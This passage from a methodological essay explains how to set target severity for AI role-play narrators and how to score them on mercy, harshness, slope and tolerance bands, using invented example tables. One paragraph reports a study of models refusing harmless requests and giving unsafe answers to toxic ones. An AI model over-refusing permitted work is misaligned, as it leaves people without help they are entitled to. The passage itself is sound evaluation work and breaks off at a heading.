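People may also slip from one sense to the other without noticing. *Does context matter?* reports the share of health states that people judged worse than death, with and without a surrounding situation. Without one, the share was 15.5% in Australia, 5.3% in Ireland and 12.2% in the United Kingdom. When people imagined having three months to live with limited support, it rose to 32.5%, 14.7% and 24.6%. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the situation plausibly made some of the states harder to bear.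 But a rater who has just read about massacres may similarly judge a broken leg differently from one who has just read a peaceful story.

A test can give very misleading results if its targets use one sense of severity and its ratings use the other. Suppose a village story has an absolute target of 3, and the narrator delivers a quarrel that takes several scenes to mend, which is a 3 in absolute terms. A judge rating in relative terms gives it a 5 because little worse ever happens in such stories. In a siege story with an absolute target of 5, a soldier loses a hand, and the same judge gives it a 3 because so many other soldiers have died. The narrator hit both targets, but it appears 2 points too harsh in the village story and 2 points too mild in the siege story.

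Absolute severity is the better choice for a test that covers several genres, because the target already accounts for genre and a relative rating would count it twice. A relative scale can still be useful within one gentle genre, where nearly every outcome might fall between 0 and 3 on the absolute scale, leaving a judge few levels to choose from. The target would then have to be set on the same relative scale.

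An absolute rating can still depend on who the character is. Losing a finger is worse for a violinist than for a singer, so it should get a higher rating for the violinist in any genre. The rating excludes only how bad things usually get in the genre.

### Choosing from labelled levels

Raters can place a text on a scale by picking from a list of labelled levels. *From None to Severe* (Zhang, Shafaei and colleagues, 2021) trained models to do this for films, using only the dialogue. The labels came from visitors to the film site IMDb, who vote on whether a film's violence, sex and nudity, profanity, substance use and frightening scenes are each none, mild, moderate or severe. After dropping films with fewer than five votes, the researchers had about 4,400 to 6,600 films for each kind of content, with scripts of around 10,000 words.

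Predictions were scored from 0 to 100, with rare severity levels counting as much as common ones. The best scores were 67.3 for profanity, 55.9 for violence and 45.7 for sex. Profanity is the easiest to predict because the swear words are in the dialogue, whereas violence such as a stabbing can happen without any dialogue.

Even perfect predictions would not measure how severe a consequence is, because the votes concern what a film depicts. Profanity can be rated severe even if it harms no character. The votes also cover a whole film rather than the outcome of one action. The 2005 film of *Pride & Prejudice* is labelled "none" for violence, as the model correctly predicted, although Lydia's elopement nearly ruins her family. Film classification bodies do consider consequences to some extent, and the BBFC may give a higher rating to scenes that dwell on a victim's pain. But this depends on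 how the film presents the pain, so a director could lower the rating by cutting away from an injury that still cripples the character.

The meaning of a label also varies with who assigns it. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine language models the subtitles of 1,012 films and asked them to predict each film's official rating in ten countries. Always guessing the most common French rating would be right for 72% of the films. The models averaged 31.6% accuracy for France, and 95.3% of their errors there were stricter than the official rating.

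Nayeem and colleagues also asked the models for the minimum age that Common Sense Media, an organization that advises parents, recommends for each film. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed too high an age in 48.3% of cases and too low an age in 20.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash more often guessed too low (50.6%) than too high (15.2%). Both models were within a year of the right age roughly 80% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

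The 0-to-6 scale defines each level by what the character loses, which avoids confusing severity with how the loss is depicted. A language model may still use the scale unevenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), several models scored political texts from 1 to 9, and their scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, rating how negative campaign advertisements were, gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. A model that scores this way would be of little use for telling a 3 from a 4 on the severity scale.

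### Comparing texts in pairs

Raters can compare two passages at a time instead of scoring each one. For severity, they would pick the passage in which the character loses more, and a statistical model would turn many such choices into a score for each passage. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and notes that educators have since used it to assess students' work.

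*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of using language models to rate intensity. The researchers tested whether models produce the intensity a user requests, much as a severity test checks whether a narrator hits its target. They set ten control levels, from 0 to 9, for each of five qualities: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 1,500 queries, 300 for each quality, and various models answered them at the different levels. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs and picked the more intense one, except for conciseness, which the researchers measured by counting words.

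The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one text's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that the judge picks it as the more intense is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If two texts have equal ratings, the judge has a 0.5 chance of choosing either one. A gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated text a 0.64 chance of being chosen, and a gap of 400 points about 0.91. Fitting the ratings means finding the values that make these probabilities best match the judge's choices.

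For anger, the examples range from "Let's work on this issue together", rated about 860 points, to "I won't tolerate this madness!", rated about 2,134. The order is less convincing in the middle, where "We're not on the same page" is rated higher than "I'm quite upset about this". Still, when Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of sentences, they picked the higher-rated one about as often as the formula predicted, over a wide range of rating gaps. The match was worse with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

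Comparing every possible pair soon takes too much work, since 1,000 passages make 499,500 pairs. Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then compared each new sentence only with those whose ratings were close to its own. In a simulation, this method reached a similar error to other strategies with as few as a third of the comparisons.

Elo ratings have no natural zero, which is a problem for a test with fixed targets. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) points out that only the differences between ratings mean anything. Adding 500 points to every passage's rating would not change any of the predictions. The ratings could show that the thief suffered more in one story than in another, but not that either outcome was a 3.

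Health researchers solve this problem with anchors. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, included "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, which fixed both ends of the scale. A severity test could include several passages that people have already agreed to place at each level from 0 to 6. A new passage that is usually judged more severe than the 3s and less severe than the 4s would then fall between them.

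Even with anchors, a gap in Elo points depends on how consistently raters tell two passages apart, not on how much worse one loss is than the other. Nearly everyone would agree that a muddy coat is worse for the thief than a clean landing, so those two passages could end up hundreds of points apart even though the difference hardly matters to her.

People may also agree on the order of losses but disagree about their size. Haagsma and Charalampous compared their Dutch weights with European ones for 140 health states and found very similar orderings, with a rank correlation of 0.942. But for 76 of those states, the Dutch weight fell outside the range of uncertainty around the European one.

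Later work has also weakened the case for comparing passages in pairs when the rater is a language model. Licht and colleagues found that comparing pairs gave better results than simply asking a model for a score, but that averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, removed this advantage. If the model puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, the passage gets 3.4. With five examples in the prompt, this method did at least as well as comparing pairs on all three of their collections of political texts.

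The weighted average does little for a model that is almost certain of every answer, and many commercial models don't provide enough of their probabilities to calculate it. A small model trained on as few as 1,000 human-judged pairs sometimes matched or beat the larger models without this difficulty. None of the texts were fiction, so these results may not carry over to stories.

With both methods, a judge may still respond to gore instead of loss. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes a design that could help detect this. A language model wrote several abstracts from the same content in the styles of different personas, and a judge picked the one that made the stronger claims. Because the content was the same, differences between the personas' scores could be attributed to style. A tester could describe the thief's broken leg once in a plain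 sentence and once with splintered bone and screaming, keeping the injury and the recovery the same, and ask the judge in which version she loses more. If the judge picked the bloody version nearly every time, it would be rating the description rather than the loss.

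## How to set the target severity for a story

Testers record how bad an outcome was on a scale from 0 to 6. To decide how bad it should have been, they need evidence about what suits the story. It can come from the player's requests, an agreement made before play, the game's rules, genre conventions, or the author of an existing story. These sources often disagree, as when someone picks a horror game and then asks that nothing bad happen to their character.

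A target should use only information that the model also receives, whatever the target's source. If the tester knows the player wants a gentle story but leaves that out of the prompt, a harsh outcome is the tester's fault.

### Requests and agreements

The player's request is the best evidence of the target severity, because the story is for them. If a player writes "You can hurt my character, but don't kill her", the target can't be a 6, and a narrator that never hurts her is too mild. Most requests are less exact. "Make it dark" could mean amputations or just a gloomy setting.

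Testers also have to separate a player's requests about tone from what the player types as part of the story. A thief who shouts "I'd sooner die than give it back" isn't asking the narrator to kill her. A player who types "I land safely" is trying to decide the outcome, as the AI Dungeon player did by claiming to have a bazooka in a bag, and isn't making a request about tone. A test can avoid this confusion by putting the player's requests in a separate note outside the story.

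Tabletop groups often discuss what they want from a game before they start. In *CATS*, O'Leary (2016) proposes a conversation of about five minutes on concept, aim, tone and subject matter. The person running the game explains what it is about, what the players are trying to do, and whether everyone can lose. The group then agrees on a tone, such as serious or "gonzo", and discusses which subjects might make anyone uncomfortable.

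Players reach this agreement before they know what will happen to their characters, so they aren't arguing to save a particular one. But the agreement can be vague. *CATS & Safety Tools* (2021), one group's notes for a game called Knave, gives the tone as "Not heroic, but not too dark and grim either", with some humor, horror, levity and wonder. That probably rules out constant triumph and constant slaughter, but allows most levels of severity in between. A short conversation also misses things. Ralya's *Turning CATS into CATSOS (“catsauce”) for RPGs* describes a group that uses CATS before almost every new game and usually finds "other stuff" it needs to discuss.

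Many groups also list lines and veils, a tool designed by Ron Edwards. Daggerheart's *Session Zero*, an advice page for players, defines a line as a topic that must not appear in any form, and a veil as one that can exist in the game's world but that players don't want the game to feature. If a player makes torture a line, nobody tortures the thief, but if it's only a veil, the watch may torture her off-page and she can lose a hand. Her loss is still a 5, and the narrator was right not to show the torture.

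### Rules and the risk a character takes

One Seven Design's *Blades in the Dark*, a tabletop game about a crew of criminals, bases the severity of harm on how much danger a character is in. The game master judges whether the character's position is controlled, risky or desperate, and a worse position leads to worse consequences. In the rulebook's example, a character, Silas, is in a desperate fight with several duelists when one of them lands a blow. Because his position is desperate, the game master inflicts the severe harm "Gut Stabbed", which is level 3, one level below fatal.

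The position depends on what the character does. Blades in the Dark's *Setting Position & Effect* gives the example of a woman alone against a small gang. If she rushes into their midst, her position is desperate. If she fights them in a narrow alley, where they can't all reach her at once, it is only risky. If she shoots from a nearby roof before they notice her, it is controlled. The gang and the genre are the same in all three cases, so a tester who set the target by genre alone would expect the same severity each time, which would be too harsh for the rooftop shot or too mild for the charge.

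The target severity has to depend on both genre and risk. For example, a tester might set the targets for failure in a grim city at 1 from a controlled position, 3 from a risky one and 5 from a desperate one. In a cozy village, the targets might be 0, 1 and 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Players can also choose to take more risk. Blades in the Dark lets a player trade a risky roll with standard effect for a desperate roll with great effect, accepting a worse failure in exchange for a better success. If the narrator then softens the failure, the player gets a chance at the better success without the added risk.

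The same game handles tone in a separate step. A player who dislikes a consequence can resist it, usually by taking stress, and the game master decides whether resisting avoids the consequence or only reduces it. Resisting avoids most consequences in a daring game but only reduces most of them in a gritty one. When Silas's player resists, "Gut Stabbed" becomes "Cut to the Ribs", and his armor then reduces that to "Bruised". The same blow has now had three severities, so testers need to say in advance which one they will rate. The first is the best choice because the other two depend on what the player does next.

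One advantage of rules is that everyone can read them before play. But they still leave room for judgment, and their units differ from those of a general severity scale. A stab in the gut that counts as level 3 harm under the rules could be a 3 or a 4 on the general scale, depending on how long Silas takes to recover.

Some rules limit only one kind of loss. Pennyway, in *Choosing Death*, doesn't allow the game master to harm a player's character directly, but allows other consequences in the story. Under this rule, the thief couldn't lose a hand but could still lose her home. Pennyway also makes a character's position worse after each bad outcome, and any new attempt starts from that worse position. The target severity should therefore be higher for a third attempt than for the first.

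### Genre and the author's own version

When nobody has stated a preference and no rules apply, a tester can base the target on what usually happens in the genre. The tester could collect similar scenes from published works, such as a hundred failed thefts from crime novels, and rate how much each thief loses. The result reflects what writers do but, as with *The New Yorker* and StoryStar, depends on which writers the tester picks.

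Novels may also be a misleading guide to role-play. A novelist decides both what the thief tries and how it turns out, and can let her act recklessly because her escape is already planned. The novelist may also need her alive for later chapters. A role-play narrator has to respond to reckless acts it didn't choose, and the story can end at any turn.

A tester could instead ask a panel of readers to each read the scene up to the player's action and pick the severity that would suit it. This gives a target for that exact scene and shows how much people disagree. However, players may want a different severity than readers do, because someone who enjoys reading about a maimed thief may not enjoy having their own character maimed.

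If the scene comes from an existing story, the tester can cut it off just after a character acts, have the model continue, and compare the outcome with the author's. (ANIMASK, covered in a later section, uses held-back continuations this way.) This compares the model with a real writer, but the author's outcome is only one of those the author might have chosen. If a bruise (1) and a broken leg (3) would work equally well in a scene, and the author and the model each choose by tossing a coin, they will disagree half the time. When they disagree, the model will look 2 points too mild or too harsh, even though it chooses the same way the author does. These errors cancel over many scenes, so authors' continuations can help reveal an average bias, but they are a poor standard for judging a single outcome.

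### Which source should win

The following order is a proposal rather than an established standard. When two sources conflict, the higher one wins:

1. Safety signals, lines and the platform's own limits
2. The player's latest explicit request
3. The agreement before play
4. The rules of the game
5. The conventions of the genre, from published works or a panel
6. The author's continuation

The sources from the second down are ranked by how closely they reflect what this player wants now. The player makes a request during the game, an agreement was made earlier, and rules are written for everyone who plays. Genre conventions describe stories by many people, and an author's continuation shows what one writer did for other readers.

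Averaging the sources can produce a target that suits nobody, although it would be simpler. If the player asks for a 1 and the genre's usual severity is 5, the average is 3, so the thief would spend several scenes in a splint when the player wanted a muddy coat. Lower-ranked sources still matter when higher-ranked ones are incomplete. For example, a request for "something grim" doesn't specify how severe the consequences of a failed theft should be, so that number has to come from the rules and the genre.

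Putting the player's request above the rules is the most debatable choice. A player might accept deadly rules and then ask for mercy after a bad roll, and a game loses its stakes if players can cancel any loss they dislike. A reasonable compromise is to apply an ordinary request from the next action onward. For example, if a player asks for milder consequences after their thief breaks a leg in a fall, the leg stays broken, but the next fall does less harm.

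The order also settles most conflicts between a genre label and the player's wishes. Someone who chooses "horror" and writes "scare me, but don't hurt my character" has asked for a low severity, whatever usually happens in horror. A label may also be a poor guide to what happens to the player's character. For example, a cozy mystery often begins with a corpse, but the player normally investigates the death.

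OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in general. The company's rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user, and finally guidelines that context can override. Within each level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged that the ranking had not fundamentally changed.

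OpenAI ranks the developer above the player. If a developer's instructions say that characters can die and that players can't turn this off, a model following the ranking should refuse a player's plea for mercy. A test should leave out such conflicts or score them separately, because otherwise an obedient model would look cruel.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave models a professional tone by default, which users could change by asking or through the subject or tone of their messages. The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio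 manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the user's comments and context are the evidence for those preferences. This supports giving the player's words high priority, but it doesn't specify how badly a failed theft should end.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A narrator trained with Anthropic's approach would presumably rely more on its own judgment of what the story needs. A tester still needs a target under either approach, to check whether the narrator's judgment is good.

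One example in the new Spec applies well to role-play. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one simple question, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all. Similarly, if a player asked for gentle stories last week and now writes "make this fight cost me something", a narrator could reasonably check once. After the player confirms, the target severity should follow the new request.

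### Why a safety signal is a ceiling

A player may need to stop something that nobody foresaw. Daggerheart explains that the X-Card, which John Stavropoulos created for tabletop games, lets anyone edit out content that makes someone uncomfortable during play. In a written role-play, the player can do the same by typing "stop, I don't want this" out of character.

A signal like this sets a ceiling, the highest severity that the narrator may still deliver:

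new target = the lower of the old target and the ceiling.

Suppose the agreement, the rules, the genre and the author's version all point to a 5, but the player signals for a 0. The average is 4, so a narrator that used it could respond to the signal by sending the thief to prison for years. Averaging would also give the signal less weight as the evidence for a grim story grew, although grim stories are probably where players need it most.

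It is also worse for the narrator to carry on after a sincere signal than to ease off unnecessarily. If it eases off unnecessarily, the story is tamer for a few turns and the player can ask for more danger. Carrying on makes a real person read something they asked not to see. Some players will no doubt use the signal to rescue a favorite character, but that does little harm. The ceiling has to apply to the next reply, since waiting even one turn would mean another turn of the same content.

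The lower edge of the tolerance band should go as well. If the ceiling is 2, anything from 0 to 2 fits, and no outcome can count as undue mercy. A test that kept the old lower edge would penalize a narrator for being kind to someone who had just asked it to stop. (A later section covers RoleFUZZER's results on how models handle safety signals.)

A ceiling may cover a single subject instead of the whole story. If a player has ruled out harm to animals, the narrator may still kill the thief but not her horse. A platform's limits can also restrict certain content without restricting how severe the consequences are. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes safeguards that make the model take extra care with graphic content and with romantic or sexualized role-play when the user is under 18. A narrator could respect both limits and still banish a thief played by a teenager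 from the city for life.

### A point, a range or a distribution

The simplest target is a single point, such as 5. It gives an exact signed error, but it is more precise than anyone's judgment of severity. A reader who thinks a 5 suits a grim scene will seldom think a 4 ruins it.

A range such as 4 to 6 allows for this, but it doesn't distinguish a narrator that always delivers a 4 from one that varies between 4, 5 and 6. Players who tried several thefts would notice the difference, because with the first narrator a thief would always go to prison and never die.

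A distribution gives each level a share of the outcomes. For a failed theft in a grim city, a tester might want a 4 in 50% of tellings, a 5 in 40% and a 6 in 10%. This makes sense when a game's rules set the odds or when players will face the same kind of danger many times. But checking it takes many tellings. A narrator that kills the thief 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the 20th power) of producing no deaths in 20 tellings, so a tester who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the narrator is too lenient.

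Testers also shouldn't turn readers' votes straight into a distribution. If half of a panel picks 2 and half picks 4, each reader may want their chosen outcome every time, rather than a narrator that alternates between the two.

For most scenes, a point with a tolerance band around it is the best compromise. The point shows the direction and size of an error, and the band shows which errors are large enough to matter.

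### One theft in three stories

In an invented example, the player's character is dining with the most powerful person in town, and two guards stand at the only door. The player types "I grab the silver cup and run." The prompt states that the guards catch her, so the model has to write only the consequences. Her position is desperate in all three versions of the scene, which differ only in the setting and the player's note.

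For the cozy village, the note specifies a gentle story in which people can fix everything by the next day. For the farce, it specifies as much silliness as possible and no lasting harm. For the grim city, it specifies that thieves lose their hands and that the character can die.

Ten readers see the full prompt, including the note, and each picks the severity that would suit this player's story. The target is the median pick. The band is the shortest run of levels that includes the target and at least eight of the ten picks.

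| Story | Readers' picks | Target | Band | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy village | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1–2 | She robbed her host in front of everyone, so it should cost her something. The player wants it mended by the next day. She might return the cup and apologize over breakfast. |
| Farce | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 1–3 | Her troubles should multiply without doing lasting harm. The cup might stick to her hand until the following morning. |
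| Grim city | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 4–6 | The player accepted maiming and death, and she could see the guards. They might cut off her hand. |

If the model has the guards lock her up for one night, the outcome is about a 2. That fits the village and the farce, at least in severity, but it is 3 points too mild for the grim city. If the guards cut off her hand, the outcome fits the grim city but is 3 points too harsh for the other two.

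The village story and the farce have the same target severity, but a stern talk about respecting other people's silverware might suit the village story and not work in the farce. A severity test won't catch this because it doesn't measure whether a scene is funny.

The farce has a wider band than the village because the readers disagreed more about it. Some thought the character's troubles should be over in a moment, while others wanted them to follow her for several scenes. The width should reflect this spread of opinion, not the uncertainty in the average. If the picks have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point, the average of 100 picks has a standard error of 0.1. If the band were based on the standard error, most of the readers' own picks would fall outside it and count as mistakes.

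Disagreement can also mean the scene is flawed. If five readers pick 1 and five pick 5, the median is 3, which none of them chose. They have probably understood the prompt in two ways, and the tester should rewrite it. It also helps to limit the range of acceptable severity in advance, perhaps to three levels, and to revise or drop any scene that needs a wider one. Otherwise the most confusing scenes would be the easiest for a model to pass.

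### Mixed, changing and unstated tones

A story in a mixed genre usually needs more than one target. In a zombie comedy, the hero might fall down the stairs six times unhurt and then die from a single bite. It makes sense to set the target at about 0 for falls and 6 for bites. With an average target of 3 for both, the hero would break his leg on the stairs and recover from the bite. The Knave group's mixture of grit and levity might also need separate targets, such as one for a tavern brawl and another for the creature in the cave.

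A story may also be meant to change in tone. If a player wants a village comedy that turns into a murder story at the harvest festival, the tester can set low targets before the festival and higher ones after it. The tester must also give the model this plan, or it would have no basis for choosing when to become harsher. Scenes around the turn could have wider bands, since some writers would darken the story gradually and others all at once.

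Players often don't specify a tone. The action they describe shows how much risk the character is taking, and the wording may hint at a genre, but neither settles how severe a failure should be. For unclear requests in general, the 2025 *Model Spec* told models to make a safe guess if they could, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. A test could therefore accept a short question about tone as a good reply. If the model narrates an outcome instead, the target range of severity should be wide enough that only extreme outcomes count as errors.

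The new Spec also lets a model use what it remembers about a person. Infobae reports an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers can consider their earlier wish for predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. Similarly, a narrator that remembered a player's taste for grim stories could mention it before the first scene. A test would have to include that memory in the prompt, and the target severity would have to reflect it.

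A player's silence after a harsh scene isn't good evidence that the scene suited them. In *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs*, Femia analyzed 303 Reddit stories about bad experiences with game masters. In 76 of them, the group had explicitly failed to communicate its expectations properly. In 24, players worried that raising a problem might ruin the game, whether or not they raised it. One player who wasn't enjoying a game kept quiet because nobody else had complained. People chose to post these stories about unusually bad games, so the counts don't show how common such silence is. People may also find it easier to correct a chatbot than a friend. Still, testers shouldn't raise a story's target severity on the grounds that earlier players didn't complain.

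### Writing the target down first

Setting every target before reading the model's outputs stops people from relabeling a story's genre. It also keeps a well-written scene, whether charming or gruesome, from persuading testers that its outcome was right.

Disappointment can also distort a player's judgment of severity. Femia set aside about fifteen Reddit posts whose writers seemed upset about how a game had turned out rather than how the game master had run it. Other users had already told most or all of these writers that they were the problem. A player who has just lost a character may sincerely feel that the narrator was too harsh, even if they had agreed to that outcome.

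In Blades in the Dark, the game master sets the position for a roll after the player chooses an action and before the dice are rolled, so both know how dangerous the attempt is. A tester can similarly record the target, the band and the reason as soon as the prompt is final, and have other people rate the outputs without seeing the targets.

Sometimes an output reveals a real mistake in a target. For example, it might include a detail from early in the prompt that the whole panel overlooked, such as that the silver cup belonged to the thief's mother. The tester should then correct the target or drop the scene for every model in the test, including those whose scores get worse. Making the change only for the model that produced the output would mean judging that model by a standard based on its own output.

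## How to score misses in both directions

A large test produces hundreds of signed errors (delivered severity minus target severity), which testers have to reduce to a few numbers. The usual ways of doing this can rank the same models in opposite orders.

In an invented example, three models each narrate one scene from each of five stories.

| Story | Target | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
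| Cozy | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Comedy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Adventure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Horror | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Grim | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Model A gives a character a broken leg in every story. Model B adjusts the consequences to the genre, but they are always one level milder than the target. Model C sends a villager in the cozy story to prison for years and matches the target only in the grim story.

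### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The mean signed error is the average of the signed errors. If scene *i* has delivered severity *d*ᵢ and target *t*ᵢ, and the test has *n* scenes,

mean signed error = (1/*n*) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ).

This gives −1 for Model B and +1.4 for Model C. Model A's errors of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 add up to 0, so it scores the same as a narrator that hit every target.

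The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel:

mean absolute error = (1/*n*) Σ |*d*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|.

Model A now scores 1.2, Model B 1.0 and Model C 1.4.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses both measures to compare language models with human graders of student essays. With a full grading guide in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave an average score within 0.05 points of the human average on a scale from 1 to 6. Its agreement with the graders on individual essays was only moderate, at 0.601 on a measure where 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS 120B, with the same guide, scored essays 0.68 points too low on average. A negative error in essay grades means the model was too harsh, but a negative error in severity means it was too lenient, so readers comparing the two fields need to check the sign.

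The absolute error has a weakness of its own, because it doesn't show whether a narrator is too kind or too cruel. Testers can fix this by splitting it in two:

mercy score = (1/*n*) Σ max(0, *t*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

harshness score = (1/*n*) Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ).

The mercy score is the average number of points by which outcomes fall short of their targets, with every other outcome counted as 0. The harshness score is the same calculation for outcomes above their targets. The two scores add up to the mean absolute error, and harshness minus mercy is the mean signed error.

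| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | 0 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Mercy score | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Harshness score | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

A test that penalized only excess leniency would give Model C a perfect score and rank it first, although it has the largest absolute error of the three models.

*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) splits errors in the same way. Forty-two people played a game of cooperation and betrayal with chatbots, and six language models estimated their personalities from the record. The models made smaller errors when they saw a person's games with five different chatbots instead of one, but overestimates still made up more than 80% of the error for conscientiousness. Absolute error alone would have shown the improvement but not the remaining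 tendency to overestimate.

Safety researchers face a similar problem when they test whether models refuse the right requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B had high rates of both errors (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%).

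The parallel with narrators is imperfect. Al Hasan and Biswas used different requests to measure each failure, while a tester can get either kind of miss from the same scene. A single outcome can't be both too mild and too harsh, but a narrator can make both kinds of miss over a whole test, as Model A does. A low mercy score is therefore no evidence of a low harshness score.

Errors can also cancel within a scene. Suppose a model narrates an adventure scene ten times with a target severity of 3, and the hero dies in five tellings and walks away unharmed in the other five. The average delivered severity is 3, but every telling missed by 3 points. Testers should therefore calculate the error of each telling before averaging. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a study of models that grade proofs from 0 to 7, calculates the models' errors for each problem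 before combining results across problems.

The same study also reports a squared version of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more. A narrator that kills the hero of one bedtime story (an error of 5) and then hits four targets has the same mean absolute error as one that misses five targets by one point each. After squaring, the death counts for 25 and the five small misses for 5 in total. Squaring may better match how players feel about these mistakes, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the levels are evenly spaced.

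### Whether severity follows the story

Model A's real fault is that it ignores the genre. Testers can measure this with the slope of the straight line that best fits delivered severity against target severity:

slope = Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) / Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²,

where *t̄* and *d̄* are the average target and the average delivered severity. The slope is the number of points by which delivered severity rises, on average, when the target rises by one. For Model C, the top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 10, so the slope is 0.3. Model A has a slope of 0, and Model B has a slope of 1.

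A slope below 1 means the narrator underreacts to differences between stories. A slope above 1 means it exaggerates them, for instance by removing all trouble from cozy stories and killing every character in grim ones. A slope of 1 isn't enough for good calibration, because a narrator can follow every change in the target and still be too mild throughout, as Model B is.

Kucia and colleagues look for flattening in another way, by comparing the standard deviation of a model's scores with that of the human scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.41 for the targets, 0.49 for Model C's outcomes and 0 for Model A's. This measures flattening directly, but it doesn't depend on which story got which outcome. A narrator that delivered 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have the right spread but a slope of −1, because it would maim the cozy villager and only muddy the grim thief's coat. A narrator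 that picked outcomes at random would have a wide spread and a slope near 0, so testers need both the slope and the standard deviation to tell a flat narrator from an erratic one.

Testers who don't trust the spacing between the scale's levels can use a measure that needs only their order. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026), which predicts how powerful a game's monsters are, uses one such measure, Somers' D. To apply it to severity, a tester would check, for every pair of stories, whether the one with the higher target got the more severe outcome. Model C gets the order right in six of the ten pairs and gives equal outcomes in the other four, for a score of 0.6. Model B scores 1 and Model A scores 0. So Model C's outcomes do vary with genre, but much less than they should.

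These differences affect how easily a developer can fix each model. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a grader's consistent lean from a small set of human scores and correcting for it. If a tester subtracted each narrator's mean signed error from all its outcomes, Model B's absolute error would fall from 1.0 to 0 and Model C's from 1.4 to 0.88. Model A's would stay at 1.2, because it has no overall lean to remove. Correcting a real narrator is harder than adding a point to a grade, because the developer would have to ask the model for harsher outcomes and test it again. The model might then make the grim stories harsher but not the comedies.

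### What the tolerance band changes

So far, every departure from the target has counted as an error. With a tolerance band, testers measure from the nearest edge of the band instead. If the band for scene *i* runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, the scores become

undue mercy = (1/*n*) Σ max(0, *l*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

undue harshness = (1/*n*) Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ).

A night in the cells for stealing the silver cup is 3 points below the grim city's target but only 2 points below the band, which starts at 4.

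If every story in the three-model example has a band of one point on either side of the target, the scores look like this:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue mercy | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Undue harshness | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Outcomes within the band | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Model B now looks flawless because each of its outcomes is defensible, but it chose the milder option all five times. Scoring each outcome against a band can miss this pattern, so testers should also publish the mean signed error from the target itself.

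The share of outcomes within the band is easy to explain, but a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by four. The share can also sound more impressive than it is, because random guesses often land in the band. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which compares a language model's predicted ratings with fans' survey ratings, notes that random guessing on a scale from 0 to 10 would be exactly right about 9% of the time. The severity scale has only seven levels, and a band of one point either side of a target between 1 and 5 covers three of them. A narrator that chose each level with equal probability would land in the band 43% of the time, so a score of 60% is only 17 percentage points better than chance.

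*The signal is the ceiling* reports exact matches, near misses, absolute error and signed error together, because no single measure can describe predictions that fail differently at different points of the scale. Narrators also fail differently at different points of the scale, so scoring them takes more than one measure too.

### When the target is a distribution

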